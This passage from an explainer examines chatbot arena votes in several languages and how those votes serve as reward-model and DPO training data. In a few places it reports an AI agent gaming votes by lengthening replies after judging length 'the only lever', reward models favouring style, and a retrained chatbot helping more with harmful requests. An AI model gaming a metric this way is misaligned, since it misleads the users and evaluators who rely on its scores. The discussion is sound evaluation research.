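| Feature | Win rate, ignoring the model | Win rate, accounting for the model | Part of the effect due to differences between models |
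|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 56.3% | 52.6% | 59% |
| Vocabulary variety | 56.9% | 53.9% | 45% |
| Sentence length | 55.3% | 50.6% | 89% |

(The last column compares log-odds.) Popular models tend to write longer sentences, but a model is hardly more likely to win when it writes longer sentences than usual. A model does win more often when it uses more bold text or more varied vocabulary than usual. This doesn't prove that either one causes the wins, since a model may use more bold text when it has more to say, and specialized terms make vocabulary more varied.

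Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the win rate to 53.7% when people voted after one prompt but only to 50.8% after several. For vocabulary variety, the win rate fell only from 53.7% to 53.2%. People who have seen more of each model may rely less on formatting, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

### Does adjusting the French ranking improve it?

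Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted ranking is not clearly more accurate, even for readers who expected GPT-5.3 to lead, because it also placed the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 4th and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th.

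*What Wins a Vote?* therefore compares the rankings with outside measures. These are some of the correlations:

| Outside measure | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
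| Chatbot Arena, French votes | 40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot Arena, French votes with style control | 40 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven tests of ability in the study and slightly raised it with Chatbot Arena's rankings, but all of these changes could be due to chance. The Epoch comparison leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it doesn't show whether their large moves were improvements.

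So there is no good evidence that the adjusted ranking is better, and the paper sensibly recommends publishing both. The ability tests are also an imperfect standard, because a model can solve hard mathematics problems and still write clumsy French, which French voters would be right to penalize. The study is good evidence about what is associated with winning in French. But it didn't measure fluency or factual accuracy, and nobody judged the battles a second time, so we can't tell from it how many of the votes were sound.

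### Do voters reward skill in the language?

The best evidence comes from a Basque arena. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ran for 14 days and collected 12,890 votes from about 1,680 people. Participants reported their education and level of Basque. They judged content and language separately, and gave an overall verdict if the two conflicted.

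The arena's ranking correlated at more than 0.80 with the models' average scores on Basque tests. Its correlation with English test scores was positive but not statistically significant, and on average it did not correlate with Spanish test scores. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded ability in Basque, not just general ability.

This was a fairly easy thing to detect, though. Eighteen of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different training, and some had seen very little Basque. Voters could presumably spot those quickly. The three strongest models were harder to separate:

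| Model | Language score | Content score | Overall score | Average on Basque tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,093 | 1,183 | 1,188 | 81.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,082 | 1,150 | 1,153 | 85.5% |
| The researchers' own 70B model | 1,083 | 1,127 | 1,141 | 77.5% |

Their language scores were nearly equal, so content must have decided most of the overall ranking. An ordinary arena vote would not have shown this, because it records only the overall result. Claude beat GPT-4o on every Basque test in the comparison but lost to it in the votes. GPT-4o's 35-point lead is small, equivalent to a win rate of about 52% by the paper's formula (55% on the usual Elo scale). GPT-4o may have had a more appealing style or been better at things that multiple-choice tests don't measure.

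Arena rankings in other languages also correlate somewhat with test scores. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compared its tests with Chatbot Arena's scores for each language and found correlations of 0.87 in Polish, 0.82 in German, 0.78 in Portuguese and 0.60 in Czech. The Czech figure could be lower just because fewer votes make a ranking noisier. A low correlation can also result from a poor test. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that a knowledge test written for Chinese correlated with the Chinese arena ranking at 0.68, while two translations of the English test MMLU correlated at only 0.47 and 0.49.

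In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), annotators compared answers to 57 questions, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 with scores on exam questions. The annotators preferred Google's small Gemma 2 27B to GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers.

This evidence is about rankings, not single votes. Checking single votes requires more than one person to judge the same pair of answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) had three people judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. It used recruited annotators and a fixed set of prompts, so its results don't carry over directly to volunteers in an arena, but an arena could copy the method.

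### Unnatural language, wrong customs and replies in English

Even people who know a language well may disagree about how natural a text sounds. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), annotators rated machine-written Estonian dialogues. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.39 on coherence and 0.32 on fluency. They described the dialogues as mostly logical but too formal, with phrases that seemed translated from English. One compared the writing to that of a "B2 level speaker, not a native", meaning an upper-intermediate learner.

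A voter who is still learning the language might not notice this, or might even prefer the simpler wording. Most of the Basque votes came from people who reported a high or native level, so learners probably had little effect there. Chatbot Arena's public releases give the language of each prompt but not how well the voter knows it. Sainz and colleagues released the votes they collected, so researchers could compare how learners and fluent speakers judged the same models.

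An answer can also be fluent but wrong for the culture. *Indic LLM-Arena* (Khan, 2025) introduces an arena for Indian languages with the example of someone asking for a good housewarming gift. A bottle of wine is a common suggestion in the West, but in India sweets or a figure of the god Ganesha would often be more suitable. Local voters are well placed to catch this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to have local arenas. However, the example is an illustration, not a finding from votes, and the launch post reports no check on vote quality. The arena sensibly held back its leaderboard until it had enough votes.

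Replies in the wrong language are another problem. Suppose a user asks a question in Polish and gets a thin answer in Polish and a thorough one in English. If she reads English well, she may reasonably vote for the English one, but her vote would mislead someone who reads only Polish. None of these arena studies reports how often this happens. Researchers could easily find out from the releases that include full answers by running a language detector on each answer and counting how often the one in the wrong language won.

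### Who votes in a small arena?

Small arenas often depend on a few institutions for their voters. *compar:IA* describes heavy use in schools and universities, and a national digital-skills program expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Science, technology and education already account for 32% of the arena's prompt topics. Work questions are probably rare, because users know the site may publish what they type. The makers also worry that presenting the site as a French project leads people to ask more about French culture than they normally would.

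Nobody has measured how much this affects the ranking. The site doesn't record age or occupation, and the votes in *What Wins a Vote?* had no user identifiers. If a class of 30 students all enter the same homework question, the published margins of error are calculated as if their votes were 30 independent opinions.

*EstLLM* ran a separate test with 74 university students, 95% of whom spoke Estonian as their first language. They took about six minutes per pair of conversations and rated naturalness and grammar separately, so they were probably more careful than most arena visitors. But they were all taking the same course in artificial intelligence, and only one student judged each pair, so we don't know how much students would have agreed.

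A few votes can also change a score more when the total is small. If the Estonian model with 110 votes had won half of them, ten more wins from one enthusiastic supporter would have raised its score by about 29 points. The same ten votes would change the score of a model with 43,000 votes by less than a tenth of a point.

The Basque arena shows that this risk is real. Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who voted quickly and dishonestly to win them. The team used automatic rules and manual checks to find and ban such users, but didn't report how many votes those users had cast. Choosing prize winners at random and capping the number of votes that count for each person would give people less reason to rush.

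## Are arena votes good training data?

A developer can use the vote of the visitor who preferred the story about the sky reflecting the sea to train a chatbot to write more answers like the story and fewer like the dry but correct explanation. One such vote does little harm, but thousands could do a lot, depending on whether their errors point in the same direction and what data the developer uses from each battle.

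### Votes, answers or only prompts

Votes usually enter training through a reward model. For a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, training adjusts the answers' scores $r$ to reduce this loss:

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score for each answer instead of each model. If the reward model scores the sky story one point below the explanation, it assigns a probability of 27% to the visitor's vote for the story. Training then raises the story's score and lowers the explanation's. Later, the developer has the chatbot write many answers and trains it to produce more answers like those that score high.

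Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score with

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot writes answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a copy frozen before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the chatbot can drift from that copy. Training on the visitor's vote directly makes the story more likely relative to the explanation.

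A developer can also use arena data without the votes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a chatbot to imitate example answers, which can come from battles. Or the developer can keep only the prompts, generate new answers and get the labels from another source.

### Why a good ranking label can be a poor training label

A ranking averages thousands of votes on each model, but a reward model has to compare two particular answers to one prompt, and the arena has only one vote on each such pair.

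Knowing which model is better doesn't help much in judging how accurate a particular answer is. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, the 20 models with the most answers had average accuracy scores between 6.5 and 8.8 out of 10. But differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model.

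A reward model learns from many votes on similar prompts, so random errors partly cancel, but it needs more data to make up for them. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, detecting a slight preference takes roughly $1/(1 - 2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The reward model also has to make harder comparisons in use than in training. Arena voters compare answers from different chatbots, while a developer often needs to pick the best of several answers from the same chatbot. These answers are usually more alike, so a small error in the scores can decide which one the training rewards.

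A reward model can also learn to favor a particular model's way of writing. *CHARM* (2025) compared the average scores that five reward models gave various chatbots with the chatbots' arena scores. The two mostly rose together, but the reward models rated some chatbots much higher than their arena scores justified. *CHARM* proposes using arena scores to correct this. That makes sense because arena scores average out random mistakes, but the correction also inherits any bias that voters share.

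### An experiment with more and more arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a chatbot gains from arena data. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, on about 166,000 examples each time, and changed only the share that came from arena battles. The other examples covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

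| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The absolute gain is 26 percentage points, which is still very large for a change in the training mix. Most of it came from raising the share of arena data to 30%.

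The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate answers rather than to prefer one answer over another. It shows that arena data helps a model do well on arena prompts, but it doesn't test whether the votes are good labels.

### Learning what people want, or fitting the arena?

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the arena. They have some good evidence that a developer could fit a model to the arena's prompts, since some prompts recur from one month to the next. Of the prompts that the platform sent to their models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Counting very similar prompts raises this to 9%.

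The topics of arena questions are also unusual, and may differ from what a company's customers ask about. Singh and colleagues cite a count of questions in the 33k release that found dozens about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

But the experiment can't show whether training on arena data only fits a model to the arena or teaches it to answer ordinary questions well. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so a chatbot can get much better at explaining things without scoring higher. The MMLU scores also don't fall steadily as the share of arena data rises. The platform's stated aim is to show which models people prefer, and by that standard, training on what its visitors ask is a reasonable way to improve.

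The gain could also have come from the answers in the arena data. If stronger models wrote many of them, the small model may have learned to imitate their answers, including the length and layout. GPT-4o may also rate that style higher. A better experiment would use one model to write the answers to both the arena prompts and the other prompts, then have people judge the trained models' answers to questions from outside the arena.

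The small arena run by Huang and colleagues provides a test with real votes. Each AI agent retrained its chatbot after receiving the 213 to 276 battles the chatbot had played. Eight of the ten chatbots then improved relative to NVIDIA's model in the style-controlled scores, and the median gain was 28 points.

On other tests, scores for chat and following instructions mostly rose slightly, while scores for knowledge and code mostly fell slightly. A chatbot's gain with voters had no clear relation to its gain on these tests (correlation −0.19). The agents may have learned things from the votes that the tests don't measure, such as how to fix incomplete answers and needless refusals. But they also had three more days of computing time and could use any other data, so we can't credit the whole gain with voters to the votes.

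### Who can train on the arena's data?

Developers don't have equal access to this data. A developer that serves its own model to the platform receives every prompt sent to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models run on someone else's servers could rely on the public releases or request 20% of the data involving their models, including the votes. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all arena prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. Each prompt goes to two models, so these shares can overlap.

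Private testing increases the share of prompts a developer collects. When Singh and colleagues went from one test model to three, their share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model.

Testing many variants and keeping the one with the highest score is also a simple way of training on votes. It favors variants that voters like, for good reasons or bad, and variants that got lucky. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margins of error. With 27 identical copies and similar margins, the best would typically score about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink the error from luck, but not an advantage gained by pleasing voters, such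 as that of Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick.

The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Its complaint about access is reasonable even if its estimates are somewhat off. The largest public release with full conversations has 140,000 battles, while the text leaderboard has more than 9 million votes.

### Chatbots trained on the public votes

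NVIDIA has used the 140k release in at least two projects. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA's own human preference ratings), a "commercially-friendly subset" of the arena votes, and artificial examples about safety. The reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then compares them. NVIDIA showed it every pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favor one position.

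The developers then trained the chatbot on the same prompts. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture of data but compares every pair of answers.

This shows that a major developer considers the votes worth using, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* doesn't compare its reward model with one trained without them, so we can't tell how much they helped. The filter it names selects votes by whether a company is allowed to use them, not by whether the voter chose well.

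Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train the same reward model once on arena votes and once on an equal number of paid labels, then compare the two versions on questions from outside the arena. The closest evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

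Most of those unchecked pairs probably had labels from AI models, so the failure is stronger evidence about large sets of inexpensive labels than about arena votes. When the researchers reversed the labels on pairs that their checks had rejected and added those pairs back, the reward model improved again, which suggests that many of the rejected labels were backwards and not just close calls.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also tested its models on arena votes. The best ones matched 77% to 80% of the 16,038 decisive votes from 2024, while GPT-4o matched 68%. If that result holds up, at most about 20% to 23% of those votes went against the answer most voters would choose. But the training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with the test votes would inflate the match rate.

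### What label noise does to a chatbot

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, so arena votes may be no worse than typical preference data. These rates can include honest differences in taste.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing labels at random before training. The table gives the resulting chatbots' win rates on Anthropic's public set of preference data. DPO is the standard method, and the other three are designed to limit the effect of wrong labels.

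| Labels reversed | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 81.2% | 82.1% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only about five points, and the drop was almost the same on a second dataset. The original labels must have contained errors too, so after the reversal they were probably close to random. Much of what the win rate measures may therefore not depend on the labels. The datasets may also have had more pairs than the training needed.

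The robust methods gave mixed results. ROPO, which gives less weight to doubtful pairs or removes them, beat DPO by about two points whether or not the researchers added noise. The sigmoid loss, which limits how much any one label can affect training, had a slightly larger advantage when they added noise. Robust DPO made no clear difference.

Other methods can make results worse when the labels are fairly clean. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), robust versions of DPO did slightly worse than the ordinary version when label noise was low and better when it was high.

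The formula for robust DPO shows a more serious problem for arena votes. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1 - \epsilon)\, L(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\, L(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

$L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label, and $\epsilon$ is the share of labels that are wrong. If the errors are random, this averages out to the loss that correct labels would have given.

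But voters' errors aren't all random. Suppose two answers are equally good and the longer one wins 56% of the time. With $\epsilon$ set to 20%, the formula treats that 56% as what remains of a stronger preference after random errors:

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.2}{1 - 2 \times 0.2} = 60\%$$

The correction has made the length bias larger. A developer should therefore deal with known biases before using a loss that assumes random noise.

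### What else can a chatbot learn from votes?

Learned verbosity has the most direct evidence. One of the AI agents in Huang and colleagues' arena concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its chatbot. By that agent's measurement, the reward model agreed with votes about as well as answer length alone did. Five of the ten chatbots wrote longer answers after this round of training.

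Reward models can also learn to favor style from other preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than one with an error. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was right 72% of the time when the two answers had similar style, but only 42% of the time when the flawed answer had the more attractive style. For the new 8-billion-parameter model trained on checked pairs, the figures were 95% and 87%. Learning from preferences therefore does not have to produce this bias.

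The evidence on flattery is weaker. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and reward models favored flattering answers, but the simple text measure of flattery mentioned earlier had no significant effect on arena votes. But training on votes may not stop a chatbot that already flatters, because ordinary raters in the study of emotional support gave similar marks to replies that endorsed the writer's view and replies that questioned it.

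Training on votes could plausibly make chatbots state errors confidently more often, since voters miss many small mistakes, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues is only weak evidence that it does. In Huang and colleagues' arena, six of the ten chatbots became more honest on a test that pressures them to lie.

Votes can also miss harms that rarely come up in an arena. After the same round, the chatbot trained by MiniMax's agent gave much more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). Three other chatbots became safer, so training on votes doesn't generally have this effect, but a gain in votes doesn't guarantee safety.

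Pooling votes from users with different preferences is a problem even when every vote is sound. Suppose 60% of people want detailed answers and 40% want short ones. A reward model trained on their pooled votes will score detailed answers slightly higher. A chatbot trained hard to maximize that score may then write detailed answers for almost everyone, including the 40% who want short ones.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate how much this kind of averaging lowers the win rate. When they chose among ten models' answers using only the prompt, the predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro was 54%, compared with the 65% mentioned earlier when they also used the user's tastes. In simulations, 40 votes from a user were enough to get more than half of the extra benefit of using that user's tastes.

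Retraining may not be the best way to raise the win rate, though. Describing the user's tastes in Gemini's instructions gave a predicted win rate of 68% on a smaller set of prompts. Much of that gain depended on how users value links in an answer, so it may not carry over to other settings.

### Which choices have support?

Relabelling a sample carefully has the best evidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways for people to check preference pairs, starting from a reward model with an average test score of 71.0:

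| What the annotators had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code | 74.2 |

The annotators in the first row were in nearly the same position as arena voters, except that they hadn't written the prompts. Their gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, while the gain with tools was eight times as large. This supports paying experts to check arena votes on factual and coding prompts first, because tools help most there. Having experts recheck 400 random battles would also estimate, to within about four or five percentage points, how often they disagree with voters.

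Adjusting for style is also well supported. A developer can estimate the effect of length from the votes, hold that estimate fixed while training the reward model, and leave it out when scoring new answers. If the estimate isn't held fixed, the reward model may learn the same bias again, because it has access to each answer's length.

A developer can also reward shorter answers directly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gave the shortest of the 16 answers to each prompt half a point more than the longest, on the five-point scale, and rewarded shorter hidden reasoning in the same way. Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. But most of the growth in length that NVIDIA wanted to stop was in the reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input, so the result is weaker evidence that the method removes a bias learned from votes.

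A developer who uses the prompts without the votes avoids voters' mistakes but still has to pay for new labels or trust an AI judge. Singh and colleagues' experiment suggests that battles are very useful even without the votes. It would also make sense to remove repeated prompts, which made up about a fifth of those Singh and colleagues received.

Filtering by voter is attractive but hard to do with the public data. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing people answers from a stronger and a weaker model and keeping the labels of those who favor the stronger one often enough. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

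$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta \left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin flips to 1.

Telling an attentive user from a coin flipper with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 40 votes if $\mu$ is 75%, and about 270 if $\mu$ is 60%. Few arena visitors vote that often, and the 140k release doesn't link a person's sessions. The platform itself could apply such a filter to its most frequent voters. This might also remove some rigged votes, but it would remove some careful people with unusual tastes.

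*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability during training, even when every item has only one label. In simulations, the method beat ordinary training on noisy labels in 152 of 162 setups, by 5 points on average. But those simulations had only three annotators, who each supplied a large number of labels, and the questions had correct answers. An arena would give the method much less information about each voter's reliability.

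Neither keeping nor dropping ties is clearly better. In the English votes that Fradkin and colleagues used, 17% were ties and 15% were "both are bad", so dropping both loses about a third of the data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's researchers left out ties and the weakest preferences in an influential 2022 project. Arena votes don't record how strong a preference is, so a developer can't use them to filter out the weakest ones.

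*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the opposite choice, a reward model for the shopping company Shopee with "tie" as a third verdict. The model beat an earlier one on Shopee's own test, but it also reasoned before answering, so the benefit of ties alone is unclear. Keeping ties seems sensible if the reward model needs to recognize when two answers are equally good. "Both are bad" should stay a separate label, because a chatbot shouldn't learn the same thing from two useless answers as from two excellent ones.

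Dating the labels costs almost nothing, and it matters mostly for "both are bad" votes, because voters' standards drift.
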